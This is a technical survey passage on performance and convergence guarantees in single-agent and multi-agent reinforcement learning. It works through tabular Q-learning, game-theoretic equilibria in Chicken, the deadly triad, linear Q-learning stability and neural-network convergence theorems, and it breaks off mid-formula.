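# Performance guarantees in deep and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why few survive when the two are combined

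## Performance guarantees in reinforcement learning: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Developers have used it for board games, poker, robot control and autonomous driving. Many of its algorithms come with a guarantee, which is a proved statement about what the algorithm will reach, or how well it will do, under stated assumptions. Most of these proofs assume a single agent and a problem small enough to store in a table. Practical systems tend to break both assumptions. They use neural networks because their problems are too large for tables, and most successful applications involve more than one agent, as Zhang, Yang and Başar noted in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

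### One agent

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The agent usually does not know the probabilities or the rewards and has to learn from experience.

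Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Mars rover that has to carry samples back to base. The rover can drive right, down a steep slope, where it is equally likely to reach the base (reward +10) or fall off a cliff (−10). Or it can drive left and take a longer route past two sites, A and B. Each leg to a site normally brings a reward of −1, but the rover has a 10% chance of getting permanently stuck on the way to A and a 20% chance between A and B, with a reward of −3 if it does. From B the rover reaches the base safely and collects +10.

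The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the number below 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ = 0.95 one can value the long route by working backwards:

- driving on from B is worth 10;
- driving on from A is worth 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2;
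- driving left from the start is worth 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) + 0.1 × (−3) ≈ 4.1.

The steep slope is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the best policy goes left. Each of these numbers is a Q-value, the expected discounted return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy, here the best one. At γ = 0.5, however, the long route is worth −0.03 and the slope becomes the better choice, so an "optimal" policy in a theorem is optimal for the discount factor the designer picked.

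Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of the value-based family, estimates the best Q-values from experience and then acts on them. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose that all the rover's estimates start at 0 and α = 0.1. The first time it drives from B to the base, its estimate for that action rises from 0 to 1. On the next trip from A to B, the update aims at −1 + 0.95 × 1 = −0.05, although the correct figure is 8.5. This is bootstrapping: the agent updates an estimate towards a target that it has itself built from current estimates. Q-learning is also off-policy, which means that it can learn about the best policy from data gathered by another. With a table of Q-values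 it converges to the right answer if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof rests on the fact that the exact version of the update, applied to all states at once, shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They give it parameters θ and move these in the direction that raises the expected return J, using the formula

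∇J(θ) = E [ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Put in words, the update makes each action more likely in proportion to its Q-value, on average over the states and actions that the policy produces. Let a single parameter set the rover's probability p of driving left, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and let it always drive right after that. Its expected return is then 4.1p, and the slope with respect to θ is 4.1p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the slope is about 1.03, and a step of size 0.1 raises p to about 0.526. In practice the agent has to estimate the expectation from samples of its own play.

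The discussion so far has assumed a tabular setting, in which each state and action can have its own number. Go has some 10^170 possible states, too many for any computer to store in a table. Function approximation instead computes values or policies from a limited set of parameters. A linear formula weights features that a designer has chosen, while a neural network learns its own features during training. The network replaces the table of Q-values in Q-learning and the table of action probabilities in policy gradient methods, and many algorithms use one network for values and another for the policy. Function approximation lets an agent generalise. In a maze, for example, it can give a sensible value to a square it has never visited because the square resembles others. But Albrecht and colleagues link the tabular guarantees to updates that change one entry at a time. When a network corrects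 its estimate for one state, it also shifts its estimates for others, including those the agent will use to build its next targets.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, the model becomes a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and many machine-learning papers call a Markov game. Each agent has its own actions and rewards, and both the rewards and the next state depend on what all the agents do. A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with only one state is a table of rewards that the agents face repeatedly. In the game of Chicken, an example of the one-state case, two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. Each cell gives driver 1's reward and then driver 2's.

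| | Driver 2 stays | Driver 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 stays** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

*Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post from the university research group UoE Agents, argues that saying each driver maximises its own return does not define a solution to the learning problem. Whether "stay" is a good policy depends on what the other driver does, so nobody can judge one agent's policy without knowing the rest. Game theorists therefore define solutions for the whole set of policies.

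The most common definition is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Chicken has three. In two, one driver stays and gets 7 while the other swerves and gets 2. In the third, each driver stays with probability 1/3 and has an expected reward of about 4.67. If both swerved, each would get 6, but that is not an equilibrium because either driver could get 7 by staying.

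A coarse correlated equilibrium is a looser concept, a distribution over joint play from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed alternative. For example, a traffic signal might pick at random, with equal chances, among the three outcomes without a collision and tell each driver what to do. Each driver then expects a payoff of (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5. A driver who decides beforehand to ignore the signal and always stay, or always swerve, would expect 4.67, so neither driver has a reason to opt out. Theorists like this concept partly because linear programming finds such an equilibrium efficiently in a one-shot game, whereas nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

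An agent's regret over a history of play is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose that over ten rounds both drivers swerve four times, driver 1 alone swerves four times, and both stay twice. Driver 1 has earned 32. Against the same moves by driver 2, always swerving would have earned 36 and always staying 28, so the regret is 4, or 0.4 a round. An agent has "no regret" if this average falls to zero or below in the long run. A limitation, as Albrecht and colleagues point out, is that the comparison holds the other agents' moves fixed. If driver 1 had swerved every time, driver 2 might have learned to stay every time, and driver 1 would have earned 20.

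Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium, by how much best-responding opponents could gain against it. If both drivers toss a fair coin, each expects 3.75, and either could get 4 by always swerving, a gain of 0.25. At a Nash equilibrium the gain is zero. (Authors differ on whether to add or average the gains across agents.)

The simplest way for multiple agents to learn is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. That environment then changes whenever the others update their policies, a problem known as non-stationarity. The term "self-play" has two meanings. Often it means only that all the agents use the same learning algorithm, which most convergence results assume. In work on games such as backgammon and Go, it means that a policy trains against itself or copies of itself. Neither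 meaning describes a market in which rival firms each run their own software.

### What a guarantee can cover

Papers use the word "guarantee" for results of very different strength. A proof that the parameters stay bounded is at the weak end. It rules out updates that send an estimate to infinity, such as one that doubles a nonzero estimate at every step, but it does not show that the parameters converge. For example, an update that flips the sign of a nonzero number at every step keeps it bounded, but the number never settles.

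Convergence rules out endless flipping between policies, but it doesn't determine which policy the algorithm settles on. For example, an algorithm with a learning rate of zero converges immediately to the policy it started with.

A proof that the limit is good requires a standard for "good". For one agent, the natural standard is the optimal policy, or a policy within a known distance of it. For several agents, it is usually an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be a poor outcome. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, for example, drivers get 4.67 each on average, while two swerving drivers would get 6 each. An approximate equilibrium can also be much worse than an exact one. Albrecht and colleagues construct a game whose only Nash equilibrium pays each agent 100. Another pair of actions pays each agent only 1, but neither can gain more than 1 by deviating from it. That pair is therefore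 close to equilibrium when measured by exploitability, even though its rewards are far below those of the Nash equilibrium.

An asymptotic result holds in the limit of infinite data and guarantees nothing about the policy after any particular amount of training. A finite-sample result typically guarantees that, after n samples, the learned policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The required n normally grows with the number of states and actions and with 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Even in tabular Q-learning, asymptotic guarantees can be at odds with practice. Setting α to 1/k at the kth visit to a state-action pair satisfies the conditions for convergence, but it can make learning so slow that practitioners commonly use a constant α, which does not satisfy them.

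With several agents, a convergence guarantee must also specify what converges. Last-iterate convergence means that the policies actually in use converge. Many theorems establish only that the average of play over the whole of training approaches an equilibrium, or, weaker still, that the average rewards do. Suppose two learning drivers rotate forever through the three collision-free outcomes. Their policies never settle, but their average play approaches an equal mixture of the three, which is the coarse correlated equilibrium of the traffic signal. This meets the average-play standard, but anyone who stops training and deploys the current policies gets whichever outcome was due at that moment. Letting each driver randomise separately at its average rate, staying one time in three, does not recover the mixture either, because the cars then collide one time in nine.

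Finally, a guarantee may or may not extend to opponents that were absent from training. A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose two pairs of drivers train separately in Chicken, and one pair settles on "driver 1 stays, driver 2 swerves" while the other settles on the reverse. Both pairs have converged to a Nash equilibrium, but if driver 1 from the first pair meets driver 2 from the second, both stay. Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are the exception, because an equilibrium policy guarantees an agent at least its equilibrium expected return against any opponent. In Chicken, the highest return an agent can guarantee itself is 2, by always swerving. A regret bound can also hold against arbitrary opponents, though it only compares the agent with its own fixed alternatives.

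### The open question and the evidence on it

Existing theory only partly establishes which of these properties hold when several agents learn at once, each with a neural network. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues described the theory of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning as scarce. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) treated a comprehensive theory of even single-agent deep reinforcement learning as still to come. Albrecht and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the known convergence results for several learners cover restricted classes of game and mostly apply to particular algorithms.

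Proofs and several kinds of observation can help predict how such a system will behave. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, and a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Simulations of learning in small games can show that cycles or chaos occur under precisely known conditions, but not how common they are in large systems. Researchers estimate how often an algorithm succeeds on a given task by repeating training experiments with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. The results need careful reading because rewards can level off while the policies are far from an equilibrium.

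Tests of finished systems run a trained policy with new partners or against opponents trained to beat it. An opponent that wins reveals a weakness and gives a lower bound on exploitability, but if the search finds no such opponent, a better search still might. Market studies, such as those of firms that set prices by algorithm, observe behaviour outside the laboratory, but researchers can seldom inspect the software and have to infer what it did from prices.

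## Proofs for one agent with tables or linear approximators

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and in 1992 he and Peter Dayan published a proof that it converges. John Tsitsiklis published another proof in 1994, treating the algorithm as a noisy way of solving a fixed-point equation. Both proofs apply when the values are stored in a table. When the values are computed by a linear formula, theorists have a satisfactory result for evaluating a fixed policy but only partial results for Q-learning, several of them from 2024 or later.

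### Tabular Q-learning

Q-learning moves its estimate for one state-action pair a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). In a finite problem with bounded rewards, the whole table converges to the best Q-values with probability 1 if three assumptions hold:

- The environment is fixed, so the transition probabilities and the distribution of rewards stay the same throughout learning.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
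- For each state-action pair, the step sizes α add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The theorem puts no other condition on how the agent behaves while it learns, so it covers even an agent that acts at random throughout.

The proof starts from the Bellman operator, the exact version of the update, which replaces every Q-value at once with the expected reward plus γ times the expected maximum Q-value at the next state. Suppose every estimate is within e of the correct value. The largest of several numbers that are each off by at most e is also off by at most e, so the maximum is within e of its correct value. Averaging over next states cannot increase the error, and the discount factor γ then shrinks it, so every new estimate is within γe of the correct value. After n rounds, the estimates are within γⁿe. A map that shrinks distances like this is a contraction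 and has exactly one fixed point, which here is the table of best Q-values.

In the Mars rover's problem, with γ = 0.95 and a table that starts at all zeros, the largest error is 10, for the drive from B to the base. One application of the operator corrects that entry, and the largest error is then 7.6, at A. After a second application it is 6.5, at the rover's starting point, and a third makes every entry exact because the rover's routes contain no loops. In problems with loops, the estimates generally approach the exact values without reaching them. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 can take 90 applications at γ = 0.95 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

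A learning agent has to work from single transitions. Once its estimate for B is correct, the rover at A sees a target of 8.5 four times in five and −3 otherwise, which averages to the correct 6.2. With a constant α of 0.1, the estimate for A would keep fluctuating around 6.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, and with α = 0.01 of about 0.3. Shrinking step sizes remove the fluctuation. Their squares must have a finite sum so that the accumulated noise stays finite, and the step sizes must have an infinite sum so that the estimate can reach the correct value however far away it starts.

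Combining the Bellman operator with the frequency of updates, as Chen and Maguluri (2026) do in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, shows why the agent must visit every pair. If the least-visited pair receives a share d of the updates, the average effect of a full-size update (α = 1) is to multiply the largest error by at most 1 − d(1 − γ). With 100 equally visited pairs and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.9999. If the agent never tries some pair, d is zero, the factor is 1, and the argument guarantees no progress. The environment must also stay fixed because the operator depends on the transition probabilities and rewards. When another agent changes its policy, these can change, which moves the fixed point.

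Chen and Maguluri show that, with a constant step size and independently drawn samples, the number of samples sufficient for an expected error of ε grows in proportion to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵d³), ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 100,000, and doubling the number of equally visited pairs multiplies it by 8. The bound is pessimistic, since more specialised analyses and algorithms do better. An agent may also choose well long before its table is accurate. The rover's two options at the start are worth 4.1 and 0, so estimates within 2 of the correct values rank the better one higher.

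The choice of step sizes can matter more than any of this. In a problem with one state, one action, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the correct value is 100. If the estimate starts at 0 and α = 1/k at the kth update, the error falls roughly as k^−0.01, and halving it takes around 10³⁰ updates. With a constant α of 0.1, halving it takes 693. The schedule α = 1/k^0.6, which also satisfies the theorem's conditions, needs about 4,300. All three sequences of estimates converge to 100 in this noiseless problem, and the asymptotic theorem gives the same guarantee for both shrinking schedules.

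### On-policy learning with a linear approximator

With a linear approximator, the value of each state or state-action pair is a weighted sum of its features, and the agent learns only the weights. The theory is strongest for prediction, the task of estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn from each state. Temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), does this with the update

w ← w + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ] φ(s),

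where φ(s) is the list of features of state s, w is the list of weights, and V(s) is their weighted sum. The bracket is the gap between the bootstrapped target and the current estimate.

With linear approximation, the contraction argument must change because the target may be values that no weights can produce. On average, the algorithm applies the Bellman operator and then a projection, which replaces the result with the nearest values that the features can represent. Projection can increase the largest error, so the largest error is no longer a useful measure of distance.

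*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the standard solution, which is to measure the distance between two sets of values by their root mean squared difference, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Projection never increases this distance. The Bellman operator for the fixed policy multiplies it by at most γ, because a state drawn from the policy's long-run distribution has a successor with the same distribution, so an error carries the same weight at the next state as at the current one. The two steps together form a contraction, and TD(0) converges when its data come from the policy it evaluates and its step sizes shrink suitably.

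Convergence leaves open how good the limit is. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved a bound for TD(λ), a family of methods in which λ sets how far the agent relies on observed rewards before it bootstraps. At λ = 0 it bootstraps after one step, and at λ = 1 it uses the whole observed return and does not bootstrap at all. The error of the limit is at most

(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve, using the same weighted measure. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 100 for λ = 0, 10.9 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1. If the best available weights gave an error of 0.5, TD(0) could in principle settle on values with an error of 50. Typical errors may be much smaller, and if the features can represent the true values exactly, the limit is exact for every λ. Raising λ tightens the bound, but it usually makes the targets noisier because they include more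 random rewards. The theorem also depends on linearity, since TD learning can diverge with a nonlinear approximator even on-policy.

### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". Kang's lecture note uses an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to itself, and every reward is zero. The approximator has one weight w and assigns the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2. The correct values are both zero, so w = 0 represents them exactly.

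Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. An update from state 1 has the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which exceeds the current value by 0.8w. It changes w to w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w. The update raises state 1's value toward its target, but it also raises state 2's value, which moves the target further away. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200 times its original size.

Updates from state 2 shrink w. The target is again 1.8w, but the current value is 2w and the feature doubles the correction, so w becomes 0.96w. If a share p of the updates come from state 1, the expected change in w is proportional to 0.8p − 0.4(1 − p), so the expected size of w grows whenever p is above one third. (In a single long run with randomly mixed updates, the threshold at this step size is slightly higher, at 34.7%.) An agent moving through the two states would leave state 1 after one step and never return. Its updates would then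 come from state 2, and w would shrink to zero. For w to grow, state 1 must appear in the data far more often than it would under the policy itself, as can happen with stored data. Kang's version has γ = 0.99 and takes 99% of the data from state 1.

Removing any one of the three ingredients cures the example:

- With a table, the value of state 2 shrinks towards zero whenever the agent updates it, and the value of state 1 follows.
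- Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return of zero, and an update from state 1 multiplies w by 0.9.
- With on-policy data, the contraction argument for TD(0) applies.

A common remedy in deep reinforcement learning is a target network, a frozen copy of the weights that the agent uses to compute targets while it fits the current weights to them. Kang shows that this does not always help when values are linear, even if the agent completes each fit before refreshing the copy. With data from state 1 alone, a frozen weight w gives a target of 1.8w, the fit reaches that target, and each refresh multiplies the weight by 1.8. With mixed data, the threshold for growth is still one third.

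Leemon Baird published a well-known counterexample of this kind in 1995. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) cites it as a source of the widespread belief that Q-learning with linear approximation may diverge. Q-learning seems an obvious candidate for divergence because its data are at least slightly off-policy. Its target uses the value of the greedy action, the one with the highest current estimate, but the agent must also try other actions to explore.

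### When linear Q-learning stays bounded

Early positive results assumed that a fixed policy gathers the data. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) proved convergence under a condition that compares the features of the actions the agent takes with those of the greedy actions. For every possible set of weights and in every direction of feature space, the squared size of the taken actions' features, averaged over the data, must be more than 2γ² times that of the greedy actions' features, where γ is the discount factor. If all actions have features of the same size, this is possible only for γ below 1/√2, or about 0.71. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for about 3% as much as an immediate one. Melo and colleagues write that practical problems will seldom meet the condition.

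*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a different sufficient condition for convergence that covers tables and some linear approximators in the same proof. In the average update, each weight's correction of its own error must outweigh the combined influence of all the other weights. Tables satisfy this condition if every state-action pair is updated, but for other linear approximators it becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. Even when it holds, Q-learning may converge to weights whose greedy policy is suboptimal.

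Adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero can force convergence. A large enough penalty η makes the solution unique, but the algorithm then solves a different problem. With a table, the penalty has the same effect as a lower discount factor. For example, in the one-state problem with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, η = 3 would change the answer from 100 to 1/(0.01 + 3), or about 0.33. Smaller penalties distort the answer less but may not ensure convergence.

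In 2024 Sean Meyn proved a result that needs neither a penalty nor a restrictive condition on the features, by changing only the exploration policy. With probability ε the agent acts at random, and otherwise it chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s, a)), where κ controls how strongly it favours actions with high estimates. Meyn's rule divides κ by the overall size of the weights once that size exceeds 1. Doubling large weights doubles every Q-value but halves κ, so the probabilities stay the same. Without this adjustment, growing weights would push the policy closer to a greedy one, which switches abruptly between actions.

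Meyn proved that under this policy the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound if ε is small enough and κ starts large enough. Roughly, when the weights are very large, the rewards are negligible beside them, so the update depends almost entirely on bootstrapping. Because the agent acts almost greedily, its data nearly match the greedy policy in the target, as in on-policy learning, and the average update then shrinks the weights. This does not conflict with the two-state example, because there the agent's policy does not determine how often each state appears in the data.

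Liu and colleagues added a rate, assuming shrinking step sizes and an environment in which random play can reach every state from every other and does not fall into a strict cycle. After an initial period, the expected squared size of the weights is at most the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the squared size of the initial weights and shrinks with time, while the other is a constant that depends on the discount factor, the numbers of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature. They use the original algorithm, without a target network or a store of past transitions. The same paper proves that tabular Q-learning converges to the correct Q-values under a similar exploration policy. The linear theorem is weaker because it bounds the expected squared size of the weights without showing that they converge.

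### Missing and multiple solutions

If linear Q-learning converges, it must converge to weights that solve the projected Bellman equation, where the average update is zero. This equation has exactly one solution when the values are stored in a table, but it can have none or several with a linear approximator.

*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) shows this with a single weight and an exploration policy that picks between two actions by a fair coin toss, whatever the current estimates. Depending on the costs and features, the equation has one stable solution, two solutions or none. In the case with two, the weight falls towards minus infinity if it starts below the lower solution. With Meyn's exploration policy, the algorithm is stable in all three of the paper's numerical cases. More generally, this policy guarantees that a solution exists, and with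 one weight the algorithm converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights, the known theory does not rule out an endless cycle, and with more than two the behaviour could be even more complicated.

The amount of exploration can change the number of solutions. Lim and Lee study a problem with one state, two actions with rewards of 0.5 and 0.48, one weight and γ = 0.99. The agent follows an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Changing only ε can give the problem no solution, one solution or several. They attribute the missing solutions to the sudden jump in the policy when the actions' estimated values change order. In another of their examples, more exploration creates a solution with the optimal policy, but that solution is unstable and Q-learning cannot converge to it. The stable solution gives a suboptimal policy.

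Such trouble can occur even when the features are good enough to represent the true Q-values. Mehta and Meyn show this with an example that has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. The agent minimises costs, so lower Q-values are better. One of the two features is the true Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) give the exact answer. The other is the Q-function for a different set of costs, and the weights (0, 1) are a second solution when the agent acts greedily.

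| State, action | True cost | Alternative cost | True Q-value | Q-value at the second solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| 0, 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1, 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

(The paper prints 3.56 for the first entry in the last column, but its costs and transition probabilities give 6.56.)

The optimal policy takes action 1 in both states. At the second solution, action 0 has the lower estimated cost in state 0, and action 1 does in state 1. An agent that acts on these estimates observes only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), for which the two sets of costs are identical, so nothing in its data contradicts the wrong Q-values. From state 0, the agent's policy has an expected discounted cost of 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

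The second solution remains even with some exploration. With ε = 0.001, it only moves from (0, 1) to about (0.008, 0.994). The agent then tries action 1 in state 0 at most about once in a thousand visits. In a table, those rare trials would eventually correct the entry for that action. Their average target is about 5.1, well below the 6.56 of action 0, so the agent would come to prefer action 1. Here, though, the same two weights determine all four Q-values, so updates from the common state-action pairs undo the effect of the rare ones.

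Mehta and Meyn plot ten runs of Q-learning from the same starting weights. Nine approach the true Q-function and one approaches the other solution. The runs differ only in their random draws, which are enough to produce different policies. The nine-to-one split does not show how often Q-learning fails in general, because it depends on the starting weights. For another test, they chose starting weights that divided 500 runs roughly equally between the two solutions.

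With fully random exploration (ε = 1), the true Q-function is the only solution in this problem, and the average update leads there from any starting weights. But Mehta and Meyn have no theory to explain this success, and in two of their three one-weight cases random exploration makes the algorithm unstable. In 1995, Baird proposed replacing the Q-learning update with gradient descent on the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. With ε = 0.001, this method also has two possible end points in the same problem.

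A run that reaches the wrong solution can look like a successful one, because in both cases the weights settle and the average update is zero. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies without any warning sign. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs and keeping the best. If each run were equally likely to reach either of two solutions, ten independent runs would all miss the better one about once in a thousand attempts. In a new problem, however, those chances are unknown, and the best policy found may still be suboptimal.

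## Proofs for one agent with neural networks

Rawat lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular problems as a practical weakness of reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods have a global guarantee in tabular problems, but convergence can take impractically long. Since 2019, theorists have proved several convergence results for neural networks, but each depends on an assumption that practical systems seldom fully meet. Some other bounds apply to neural networks, but at realistic discount factors they allow losses larger than the largest possible return.

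### Divergence with on-policy data

TD(0) with a linear approximator converges when its data come from the policy it evaluates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that it can fail to converge when the approximator is nonlinear. Their example has three states in a cycle. At each step the agent stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the next state. Every reward is zero, so the correct values are all zero. A single parameter ω determines the three estimated values. Plotted as a point in space, these values spiral slowly outward around the origin as ω increases.

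Later papers use this example to test algorithms meant to converge with nonlinear approximators. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) gives the formula for the spiral. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) uses γ = 0.9 and a growth rate of 0.1, which roughly doubles the values with each full turn.

| State | Current value | Bootstrapped target | Change in value per unit of ω |
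|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

For each state, TD(0) multiplies the gap between target and value by the effect of ω on that value. The agent visits the states equally often, so the average update is proportional to (−0.31 + 2.03 − 0.16)/3 = 0.52. The update is positive mainly because of the gap at state 2, so ω rises and the values move further from zero. The spiral has the same shape at every scale, so the average update is positive for every ω. Lowering ω instead would have brought all three values arbitrarily close to zero.

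Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the average update with very small steps and did not give a full proof for the random algorithm. They called their approximator "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could diverge in this way. The example also depends on the agent moving around the cycle in only one direction. Yann Ollivier proved in 2018 that if the agent moves between any two states equally often in both directions, TD(0) is a form of gradient descent on an error measure, whatever the approximator.

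### Very wide networks

Agazzi and Lu (2019) showed in *TD Learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation* that TD learning can converge even on this example if one multiplies the approximator's output by a large enough number. Tiny changes in ω are then enough to fit the values, so learning stays on a short piece of the spiral, which is nearly straight. Very wide neural networks can behave similarly because many small changes to their weights add up to a large change in the output.

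*Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to prove that TD(0) converges when it trains a network to evaluate a fixed policy. The main theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output for any given input during training, the network's output is a linear function of the hidden weights, and the contraction argument for linear TD(0) applies.

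To limit switching, the algorithm keeps the hidden weights within a distance B of their random starting values. Spread over m units, this lets each unit's weights move by about B/√m. With B = 1.4 and 10,000 units, that is 0.014, whereas a unit's initial weights have a length of about 1. After T updates, the expected squared distance from the linearised network's solution is at most

16(B² + σ²) / ((1 − γ)²√T),

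where σ² reflects sampling noise, plus terms that shrink as the network gets wider.

Suppose the rewards are scaled so that no value exceeds 1. The linearised network then needs a B of about 1.4 to output a value of 1. At γ = 0.99, even without the sampling noise, the expression comes to about 320,000/√T. It falls to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the largest value, after about 10¹⁵ updates. By comparison, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games in 2015, trained on 50 million frames per game. The slowest of the width terms shrinks as m^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many units. Training may be far faster than an upper bound suggests, but the theorem guarantees little for networks of ordinary size.

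The algorithm also trains only the hidden layer and returns the average of the weights over training. The distance from its solution to the true Q-values can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest distance the linearised network could achieve, as with linear TD(0).

For Q-learning, Cai and colleagues add a condition on the exploration policy. For any two settings of the weights, the mean squared difference between their Q-values, over the actions the agent takes, must exceed γ² times the mean squared difference between their highest Q-values in each state. This condition is weaker than a similar one that Melo and colleagues used for linear Q-learning, but it still fails for a table of Q-values at any γ above 0.71 if the agent chooses between two actions at random. Two tables can differ only in the value of the best action, which the agent takes half the time, so the first mean squared difference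 is only half the second. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and say they know of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning.

Pan Xu and Quanquan Gu extended the analysis to consecutive transitions in 2020. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* that this result still relies on conditions about a fixed policy. They also describe a 2023 theorem that gives much faster convergence but assumes that the network starts close to the solution.

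The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe the near-linear model behind these proofs as a "tractable toy, but with no feature learning". The random starting weights fix the features, and training only reweights them, although learned features are a main reason for using a neural network. The proofs also typically need learning rates that shrink in proportion to the width, according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026). That paper drops the near-linear assumption for supervised learning, but it guarantees only that training gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best solution.

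*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) brings the theory closer to practice. It derives a formula for how an infinitely wide network's Q-values change when the data vary from batch to batch and the algorithm uses a target network. An earlier analysis of this kind, in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025), assumed a fixed data set, a fixed policy and no target network. The new formula still assumes infinite width and a deterministic environment, and St-Arnaud and colleagues tested it on a grid world.

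Li and colleagues instead proved a result for networks of finite width that do learn features. They constructed a family of problems in which each episode has H stages and the agent observes a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Rewards and transitions depend on unknown quadratic functions of the observation. Each stage has its own network for estimating Q-values. The agent acts at random while it makes K updates, each on a fresh batch of episodes, and then follows the greedy policy. The last stage's network is the first to learn useful estimates, which provide informative targets for the previous stage even while they are inaccurate.

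Updating the whole network produces a response to the quadratic signal 2(d + 1) times as large as updating only the output layer, or 22 times as large for d = 10. Apart from errors due to sampling and finite width, the prediction error shrinks exponentially in K/(Hd). The average regret per episode falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of episodes, so reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes.

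This theorem depends heavily on the probability density of the agent's next observation staying within 50% of a uniform distribution, whatever the agent does. Random play therefore reaches every region with similar frequency at every stage, and no mistake can cut the agent off from later rewards. Mazes and Go do not have this property.

### Fitted Q-iteration with well-covered data

Jianqing Fan and colleagues took a different approach in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2020). They studied neural fitted Q-iteration, which works in rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws transitions from a fixed distribution, computes targets with the current network and trains a new network to fit those targets as closely as it can. If the typical error of each fit is at most ε and the largest reward is R, the final policy's Q-values fall short of the optimal ones, on average, by at most

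2φγε/(1 − γ)² + 4γ^(K+1)R/(1 − γ)²

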